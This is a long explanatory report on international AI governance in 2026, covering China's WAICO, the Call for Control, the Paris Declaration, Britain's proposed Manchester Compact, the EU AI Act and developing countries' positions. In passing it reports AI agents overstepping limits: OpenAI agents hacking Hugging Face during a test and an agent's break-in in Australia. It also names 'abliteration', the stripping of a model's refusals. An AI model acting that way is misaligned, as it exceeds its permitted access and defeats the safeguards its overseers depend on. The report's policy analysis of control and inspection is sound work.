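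WAICO has barely begun work. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement establishing it, by a decision of the standing committee of its legislature. That day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about getting the organisation into operation, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

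### Development, trade and a little safety

WAICO's planned work is mostly about development. Its first priority is to build members' ability to use AI, through training, technical cooperation and joint research, so that developing countries benefit equally. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects and help members with "AI+", China's term for using AI across the economy. A third task is to support the UN and its development goals. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more technical functions, such as harmonising standards and making systems work together.

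Safety is among the organisation's aims. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement refers to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and RCC mentions promoting safe and trustworthy AI. WAICO is most likely to take up frontier risk through technical standards, since a standard for testing models could cover dangerous abilities. But its announced tasks do not include incident reporting, tests of frontier models or preparations for a loss of control. Xinhua also reported in July that prospective members had been assured that joining would place no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but a government that read the assurance would be unlikely to expect inspections.

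The July conference achieved more on applications. According to Tanner and colleagues, China's state planning agency released a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including "security governance". Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists a separate plan on AI ethics among the conference's results.

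A member that wants cheap AI for its schools can get good open-weight models from Chinese companies, and for many governments this benefit may be the main reason to join. But an organisation set up partly to spread models that nobody can withdraw once they are released would be in an awkward position if one of them turned out to help people make pathogens.

### A vehicle for influence?

Outlook Business called WAICO a bid to challenge American influence over the rules, and Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an "alternative institutional structure". Influence is very likely one of the motives, since China proposed the organisation and hosts it. If dozens of countries build public services around Chinese models and technical standards, changing suppliers later will be expensive.

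WAICO also fits awkwardly with Beijing's own argument about the UN. Its 38 members are only about a fifth of the UN's membership. On 31 July, the day seven of the later members signed, Fu promised that China would consult other countries on major questions of AI governance through the UN, according to China Daily (2026). Beijing could be using the UN for general principles and WAICO for practical help. It could also be keeping WAICO as an alternative in case it doesn't get what it wants at the UN.

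Chinese officials reply that any country is welcome to join and that members remain free to work with others. The second claim has some support, since Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so he evidently did not see WAICO as an affront to the UN. The United States seeks influence too, and Pax Silica ties its partners to American technology in much the same way.

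For anyone worried about frontier models, WAICO's lack of inspection powers is a more serious weakness than Chinese influence. Even if Beijing had no control over it, WAICO would have no way to find out what a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco was training. No international AI body has this power yet, and WAICO could gain it later, but the comparison with nuclear inspection isn't encouraging. The IAEA's 1956 statute already included safeguards against military use, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors most of their present work. WAICO's members would first have to agree that inspection was part of its job.

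### China's rules at home

Beijing's rules for its own companies are some evidence of what it would accept abroad. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules on content. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Chinese developers are used to mandatory checks by the state, so a coordinated requirement to test models before release, like the one in the Call for Control, would be less new to them than to American companies.

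But Chinese regulators have focused mainly on other dangers, such as what chatbots tell people, including about politics. The 2023 measures do not apply to a model that its developer keeps in-house, so they would not yet cover a system that got out of control during training or internal use.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of official guidelines, comes closer to addressing frontier risk. Its first edition, published in 2024, covered the possibility that AI might escape human control. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reports that the authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, with a revised classification of risks and updated advice on countermeasures. The release came nine days before the Security Council met and may have been timed partly with foreign audiences in mind. Companies do not break the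 law merely by disregarding the advice.

Chinese research bodies have also looked for foreign partners. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and model-testing capacity. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing would accept common tests, at least if it helped to design them.

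Sceptics see a gap between China's caution about AI and its push to adopt it quickly. Zhang recalls that in 2023 Chinese diplomats warned the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway horse". Two years later the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Chinese officials answer that development and safety deserve equal weight, a position Fu repeated in September 2026. They have a point, because using existing models in factories and clinics is quite different from racing to build a system nobody understands. But the distinction is less reassuring because DeepSeek and Alibaba have both said they want to build AI far more capable than today's, and the Chinese government has not told them to stop.

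### Inspection and limits on development

China does not appear to have endorsed foreign inspection of AI developers or any limit on what they may build. In 2023 it was willing to discuss an institution that would "govern" AI, but it did not propose giving that institution inspectors. In the reported parts of his 2026 statements, Fu did not ask for a pause or a cap.

China does accept inspection in other fields. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. The same inspectors visit American plants, so Beijing's usual complaint that a few countries impose rules on the rest does not apply. An AI agreement on similar terms would be consistent with what Chinese diplomats say they want, but it would be harder to accept, because China gave up chemical weapons before admitting the inspectors, whereas it regards AI as central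 to its economic future.

The nearest precedents for limits concern weapons. In 2018 China told a UN meeting in Geneva that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In November 2024 Xi agreed with Joe Biden that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed on in September 2026 deals with accidents after they happen. None of these restricts which models Chinese companies can train.

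## Europe, Britain, Singapore and their partners: common standards and possibly a new institution

Between September and November 2026, a shifting group of governments asked for closer outside checks on frontier AI developers than either the United States or China has proposed. Most are middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or technical influence that do not lead in frontier AI. They broadly agree that independent experts should test the strongest models and that governments should warn one another about serious accidents. They have not agreed on whether this requires a treaty, a new agency or only better use of existing bodies. None of the texts they signed that autumn is legally binding.

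### The Call for Control

Each of the Call's three demands is directed at a different group. The first, for companies, is mandatory testing before release. Companies should also accept independent evaluation and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. The second, for governments and regional organisations, concerns common standards and incident reports. The third is for UN members to explore creating an institution, building on existing mechanisms.

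The Call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, which is odd because a company can't make anything mandatory for itself. The signatories may intend to pass laws, or they may hope that developers will bind themselves. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the Call as seeking "binding" government oversight, which is a reasonable guess at the intention but stronger than the wording. The signatories themselves committed to very little, and a government that signed in September could keep its word without passing any law.

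One of the institution's functions would be to convene states when models cross "capability thresholds", which might include the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The Call would give it no power to stop a model's release. To know that a model had crossed a threshold, the institution would need testers with good access to the model, so the third demand depends heavily on companies or their home governments granting the first.

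The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides the countries already mentioned, it includes Australia, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had already signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so signing any of these is weak evidence of which camp a country belongs to. The signatories also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits, and promised to help all regions get expertise and trusted testing. That probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

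The Call remained open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, which suggests that one more government had joined overnight. The signatories at launch did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India or Brazil. Half of the ten members of the international network of safety institutes did not sign, and neither did 19 of the EU's 27 member states, although Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned whether global rules could be effective without the United States and China.

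### Singapore's convention and the case against a halt

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than the Call on 26 September, when he told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that establishes principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Members of the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, did not agree on binding emission targets for rich countries until the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

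This approach is attractive for AI because governments that cannot agree on a capability threshold today could still agree on who will meet to set one and how they will decide. The drawback is that waiting five years for the first Kyoto-style protocol would be a very long delay in AI.

Balakrishnan also said that the world "may" need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA do in their fields. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards so that networks can connect, while the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Balakrishnan stressed common technical standards, so his remark is better read as interest in a body that sets standards than as a call for AI inspectors.

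Balakrishnan did not want a halt. "The genie is already out of the bottle," he said, and it was too late to stop because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the "huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models. A day earlier, he had given the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd another reason to doubt that China would stop. He said China missed an industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, so it has no intention of missing this one.

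This argument is about whether states would accept a halt, and it leaves open whether a halt would be good. Someone who thinks the next generation of models might escape human control would say that a treaty has to overcome this rivalry. Rivalry and profit also work against the testing and "clear limits" on autonomous systems that Balakrishnan asked for. He would probably answer that these measures burden developers much less than stopping would, so governments are more likely to secure them. He made a comparison with driving, where good brakes and shared traffic rules let people go fast safely. The comparison holds only if someone knows how to build the brakes, and that is still in doubt for the most capable future systems.

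Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked in his UN speech for a common international legal framework for AI. His foreign minister had already signed the Call. Such a framework could be anything from a short treaty of principles to a detailed code, but even the short treaty would go beyond the Call by placing legal duties on states.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is the only international text from that autumn that both companies and governments signed.

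The Dutch list has nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Other lists differ slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan.

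The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta also did not sign, and no Chinese developer is on either list. Germany, Singapore and Australia, which had all backed the Call for Control, are missing too. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. Hugging Face hosts open models, and OpenAI's agents had hacked it during a test in the summer.

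The signatories made three commitments, each with a firmer and a softer part.

| Commitment | Firmer promises | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation and risk management | Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository for them | The repository "could encompass" testing methods, benchmarks and results |
| Responsibility and accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose known risks and install ways to shut models down | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
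| Information sharing and early warning | Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The promise of "strict compliance" has force only where a national authority has set a standard, even though it sounds like the strongest of the promises. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the minimum standards planned in the United States belong to a voluntary scheme, so the promise requires little of developers in those two countries.

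The shutdown promise is more substantial. Developers promised to build in ways to pause or stop a model "including during training and internal use", so the promise, unlike China's 2023 rules, covers models that a company never releases. However, it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models. The declaration also mentions a related problem, "abliteration", which means altering a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Developers acknowledged the risk and the importance of addressing it, but did not say how they would.

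On cross-border harm, governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, but they did not commit to changing any law. The incident-sharing clause is similarly tentative, which is disappointing because the Call's supporters had asked for shared reporting seven weeks earlier. Some caution is understandable, since attackers can also use a report of a serious flaw to find it.

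The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, since a developer could publish poor test results, describe the risks honestly and still release the model without breaking its commitments. However, results in a common format would let outsiders compare companies, and a company that had promised to publish them would find it awkward to stop.

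### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain hosted the first summit and founded the first safety institute, but it was slow to join the group. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, did not sign the Call for Control. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a single set of global principles and standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he promised to bring in other initiatives, including Norway's.

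Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought this inadequate. Jones suggested that the government wanted to stay in step with Washington partly because AISI, Britain's safety institute, has special access to American models. That access is valuable and depends on goodwill, but Jones saw no reason why it should stop Britain from signing. Jones proposed that Britain sign and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the Call. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, wanted to go much further, with a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI and an international AI safety agency.

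Britain did sign the Paris Declaration, and three days later it signed a bilateral statement with Norway, one of the Call's two founders. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six areas in which the two governments will explore cooperation, including computing infrastructure, defence and research. AISI and its counterpart AI Norway will share testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The ministers also want to find ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce each other internationally. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and much of it concerns industrial policy. Its main diplomatic use may be to connect Norway's initiative with the one Britain was preparing.

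Burnham presented that initiative on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. He had just received a letter from AISI, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

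Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would rest on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
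- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine and keep it away from bad actors.

The first guardrail could be the most demanding. AISI wrote that nobody can yet show that control methods will work on much more capable systems. If that is right, a strict rule that humans must "always retain control" would limit development by forbidding anyone to build those systems until somebody can show it. Burnham has not drawn this conclusion in public, and a G20 text would more likely treat control as an aim than as a strict rule.

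Burnham was more specific about verification, suggesting that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This comes closer to inspection than anything in the Paris Declaration. The fourth guardrail could cause trouble with other governments. Burnham said that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with open-weight models. A government that relies on such models will want to know who decides which actors are good.

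The G20's advantage is that the United States, China and India all belong to it. But it cannot make law, and it works by consensus, so any of them could block or dilute the text. Its members have also already adopted a quite different text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Information Centre, 2026), at a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September. The compact opens with AI's promise for industry, productivity and economic growth.

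AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suggested that the timetable could change dramatically.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, told Burnham that the principles were "really good to hear" and close to his committee's own. He then asked whether companies would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, were worried and wanted governments to intervene. That is encouraging, but people who want guardrails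 in general may still resist a particular inspection.

Burnham will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). At the end of September, ministers still preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as presenting itself as a global leader while struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

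Byrne's committee had found ten gaps in those rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, so it is not guaranteed to see a model before release. Britain also has no power to halt a deployment and places no general duty on developers to report incidents. The committee is now gathering evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue in 2027.

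Burnham's order of work makes some sense, because a British law that clashed with a later international standard would need rewriting. But a government has a stronger case for asking others to make reporting mandatory if it already does so at home. As the committee observed, most leading developers are also outside Britain's jurisdiction, a problem the EU has partly overcome.

### What the EU can require of foreign developers

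The EU has signed the Call for Control and already has a law in force. The AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Commission can update.

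The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, have independent experts examine a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

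So for any company that wants European customers, much of what the Call's supporters request is already law. But the Act has three important limits. Developers run their own tests, and no official has to approve a model before release. The Act largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only in its own research, though these are often the most capable and a loss of control could begin with one of them. Finally, a withdrawal order would not remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

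### Leverage, and objections from two directions

The coalition's case begins with its members' exposure to harm from AI, such as the OpenAI agent's break-in in Australia. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a November attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Britain's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. This exposure gives such countries a good claim to a say in how companies test the models, but it doesn't give them the power to make a company in California act on their views.

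Access to their markets might provide one. A developer would lose a great deal of revenue by leaving the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia at once, and passing one common test would be cheaper than passing five different ones. Most leading Western developers have stayed in the EU since the AI Act took effect. The threat of exclusion is weaker when the coalition needs a developer's product more than the developer needs the coalition's market. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Governments will also find it harder to ban a frontier model as hospitals and tax offices come to rely on such models.

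The third argument is that someone has to start. Testers in Oslo and Singapore can agree on methods and a form for reporting incidents now, and the United States or China could adopt them later, perhaps quickly after an accident. Canada and Norway similarly helped to conclude a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. But the members of that treaty were giving up their own weapons, whereas most supporters of the Call have no frontier models to restrain. Such a coalition can also lose members. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all backed the Call, left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia.

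Campaigners think the coalition is asking for too little. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' statements but wanted every country to act immediately. He called on governments to license systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and stop work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. He also wanted them to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

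This last demand is awkward for the coalition because its members could meet it without Washington's or Beijing's consent. None of the autumn texts contains a threat to do so, probably because a country that excluded OpenAI on its own would lose a useful tool, and perhaps some American goodwill, while the dangerous research continued elsewhere. A joint exclusion would be more effective, but the governments are far from agreeing on one, having so far agreed only to "explore" an institution.

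The Trump administration has the opposite objection. Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," in the same speech where he rejected a "globalist scheme of control". This objection is stronger against mandatory testing than against the institution the Call envisages. If foreign governments decide what tests an American model must pass before release, they gain some power over an American company's product, and a badly designed test could keep a useful model off the market for months.

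Countries routinely set conditions for foreign cars and medicines sold to their people. By Michael Kratsios's own argument about sovereignty, the European Parliament is entitled to decide which models companies may sell to Europeans.

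## States that put access and development first

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The group accepts that AI must be safe, but its members worry more about being left without the technology and having to follow rules that richer countries wrote.

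### The case against exclusion

American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such centre, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

Many of these countries have also had little say in the rules. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international AI governance initiatives (cited in Stauffacher 2026, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*). That count predates the New Delhi Declaration, but signing a finished text gives a government much less influence than drafting one.

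The Group of 77 wants more than access to American chatbots. It expects the next divide to be over "the capacity to shape technology", which requires engineers, regulators and universities as well as chips. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation run jointly by developing countries, asked for a real part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". This is a request to help write the safety rules rather than to be exempt from them.

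Safety rules can unintentionally keep a country from developing or using AI. If every developer has to pay for an outside evaluation, the cost will burden a start-up in Lagos far more than OpenAI. This objection is weak against rules that apply only to frontier models. No African company is known to have trained a model near the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so mandatory testing above that line would cost African developers nothing directly. The objection is much stronger against limits on open-weight models, which are often the cheapest way for a poorer country to get a good model. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI partly so that countries don't depend on a single supplier.

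Dependence on foreign models and data centres has already caused problems. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply partnership, wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models, according to speakers at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues. Stauffacher describes how attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Those countries needed their own computing capacity, and better access to foreign models would not have helped them.

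### Brazil, India and the African states

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wants binding power over companies as well as a share of the technology. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called for multilateral governance of AI and warned that power could end up with a few countries and corporations, according to Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026). On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules, according to Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026). He also said that Brazil does not fit in anyone's backyard, which Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, interpreted as a message to Donald Trump that would help Lula's re-election campaign.

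Not all developing countries share Lula's fear of a few companies. Javier Milei of Argentina, which also belongs to the Group of 77, fears governments instead. Both leaders can sign a joint statement about development because it leaves open how strictly to regulate AI developers.

India has put public money into computing. At the New Delhi summit it reported that its national programme had 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, with another 24,000 to come, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. That is a lot for a public programme, though the largest American companies have hundreds of thousands. India has enough engineers to hope to build its own frontier models one day, so a limit on training would hold it back more than it would Kenya. This may be one reason it has favoured voluntary measures, joined Pax Silica and stayed off the first list of supporters of the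 Call for Control.

African governments have mostly treated AI as a means to development. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that covers skills, investment and infrastructure, as well as risk reduction. In July 2026 Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of government and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

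Yet Kenya and South Africa also signed the Call for Control, and signing made sense for them. Mandatory testing would put most of the work on companies in California, so a hospital in Nairobi would get a safer model without Kenya first having to build a large testing institute. On this reasoning, countries that cannot test frontier models themselves have more to gain from common tests than Britain does.

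### The Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel

The governments in this camp mostly want to coordinate through the UN, where each has a vote. The present process began in September 2024, when UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning that no state, including the United States, insisted on a vote.

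The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a three-year remit and 40 members from all five UN regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, according to the South African news site IT-Online. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also traced the AI divide to a lack of influence over how companies develop the technology, much as the Group of 77 does.

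Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicise the evidence. The UN's climate panel takes a similar approach. Leaving out recommendations probably makes the findings harder for a hostile government to dismiss, but it disadvantages the countries the process is meant to help. A government with three AI specialists may need the advice, because it is less able than one with hundreds to work out what to do about a finding.

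Critics also dispute whether the panel is independent. In an article listed by Tanner and colleagues, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended a scientific panel.

The panel's members are reasonably independent on paper, since they answer to no government, company or UN office. Informal pressure is harder to rule out. Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, and experts at the meeting Tanner and colleagues summarised complained that outsiders see little of how the labs manage risk. Even an independent panel could therefore know only what the companies choose to publish. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also campaigns in his own name for verifiable agreements between states, which may lead some governments to doubt the panel's neutrality.

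### The Global Dialogue

The panel's evidence feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth.

Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" in which participants compare practices and review the panel's evidence but do not draft a treaty. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the UN has no authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments. They argue that another forum for raising concerns adds little because years of research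 have already documented many of the harms under discussion.

The Geneva meeting did more to move governments toward firmer agreement on development than on frontier risk. Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to verify risks. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, ended it by naming four areas of emerging convergence, which did not include control of frontier systems. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four as AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

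The second session will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not yet mandated any later sessions. Guterres, who did more than anyone to set up this process, is also stepping down after ten years in office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor will therefore matter a great deal for AI.

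### What 1,500 submissions show

The UN invited written contributions before the Geneva session and received more than 1,500. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference does not necessarily mean that governments want the technology while their citizens want protection from it.

The ranking can't support that conclusion. It probably comes from a question that asked which themes were priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", reproduced in a joint submission by two digital rights organisations (CCG and GNI, 2026). A ministry may have chosen capacity-building because it hoped to contribute or gain there, while still thinking safety more important for the world. The figure for governments also combines all their answers, so it can't show how Kenya's differed from Germany's.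 Respondents outside government were those with the time and interest to reply, so they aren't a representative sample of the public.

Here too, "safety" can mean anything from protecting children from chatbots to keeping control of a frontier model, so a charity's ranking it first does not amount to endorsing an international AI agency.

The consultation suggests that people outside rich countries also care about safety, contrary to a common assumption. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Governments can't have sent many, since even one from each of the UN's 193 members would have made up only about an eighth of the total. So many people in Asia and Africa probably put safety first, whatever their governments chose.

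### Access in return for restraint

One way to combine the two aims is a bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection. In return, Article IV promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Stauffacher, of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a similar bargain for AI. A narrow set of binding rules would cover loss of control and the most serious kinds of misuse, and the same agreement would commit the leading countries to share technology. He thinks that without this commitment, most states would see the rules as the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them".

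Computing power is the most obvious thing to offer. Several countries could share a regional data centre, or the leaders could reserve time for them in existing ones. Donated chips are useless without electricity and engineers, so Stauffacher wants development banks to pay for all three.

A country can adapt a fully open model to its own languages and health service for far less than it would cost to train one. Switzerland's Apertus is one such model, and even its training data is open. But an open-weight model gives its supplier little leverage, because the supplier can't take it back if the country breaks its promises. A supplier can cut off access to a model it hosts, but these governments want to escape that kind of dependence.

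Help with evaluation serves both aims best. A tester in Nairobi who can check whether a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili protects Kenyans and may also find a flaw that testers in London missed. In a paper funded by Norway, Camelli and de Mooij propose a single global roadmap that includes a common framework for testing frontier models and a framework for access to computing.

The nuclear comparison fails in one important respect. Most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up the option of building a bomb, whereas most developing countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. The limits would fall mainly on the United States and China, which would also have to supply much of the technology. In return, poorer states could buy only from companies that comply and refuse to host training runs that break the rules, which would matter if developers looked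 for a permissive country with cheap power.

The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes another way to divide the burden, "common but differentiated responsibilities". In climate treaties, this principle gives every state duties but gives richer states heavier ones. It fits frontier AI fairly well because a few countries create most of the risk. China complicates this because it speaks alongside the Group of 77 but has the world's second-largest share of AI computing power. The heavier duties would have to depend on what a country's developers can build rather than on its average income.

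### Doubts about the offer

Stauffacher himself notes that many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully kept their promises under Article IV. India's history shows why such promises are hard to keep. In 1974 India, which had refused to sign the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then tightened their rules, which also made civil technology harder for other developing countries to get. In 2008 the same exporters made an exception that gave India access to civil nuclear trade without joining the treaty. Misuse of technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be a worse problem for AI suppliers, because a model that helps design vaccines may also help design a pathogen.

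A bargain that gives states access to AI technology in exchange for limits on frontier AI only works if they can't get the technology without it, and at present they can. The United States offers partners technology through Pax Silica, and China offers open-weight models and training, in part through its new organisation in Shanghai. Neither country asks recipients to accept such limits.

The other reason for doubt is the lack of public funding. At the Geneva opening, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to recommend a Global Fund for AI to the General Assembly, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN training network. But even the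 Group of 77 asked only for "voluntary" financing. Donors could stop contributing at any time, so such a fund would be weak compensation for a binding limit.

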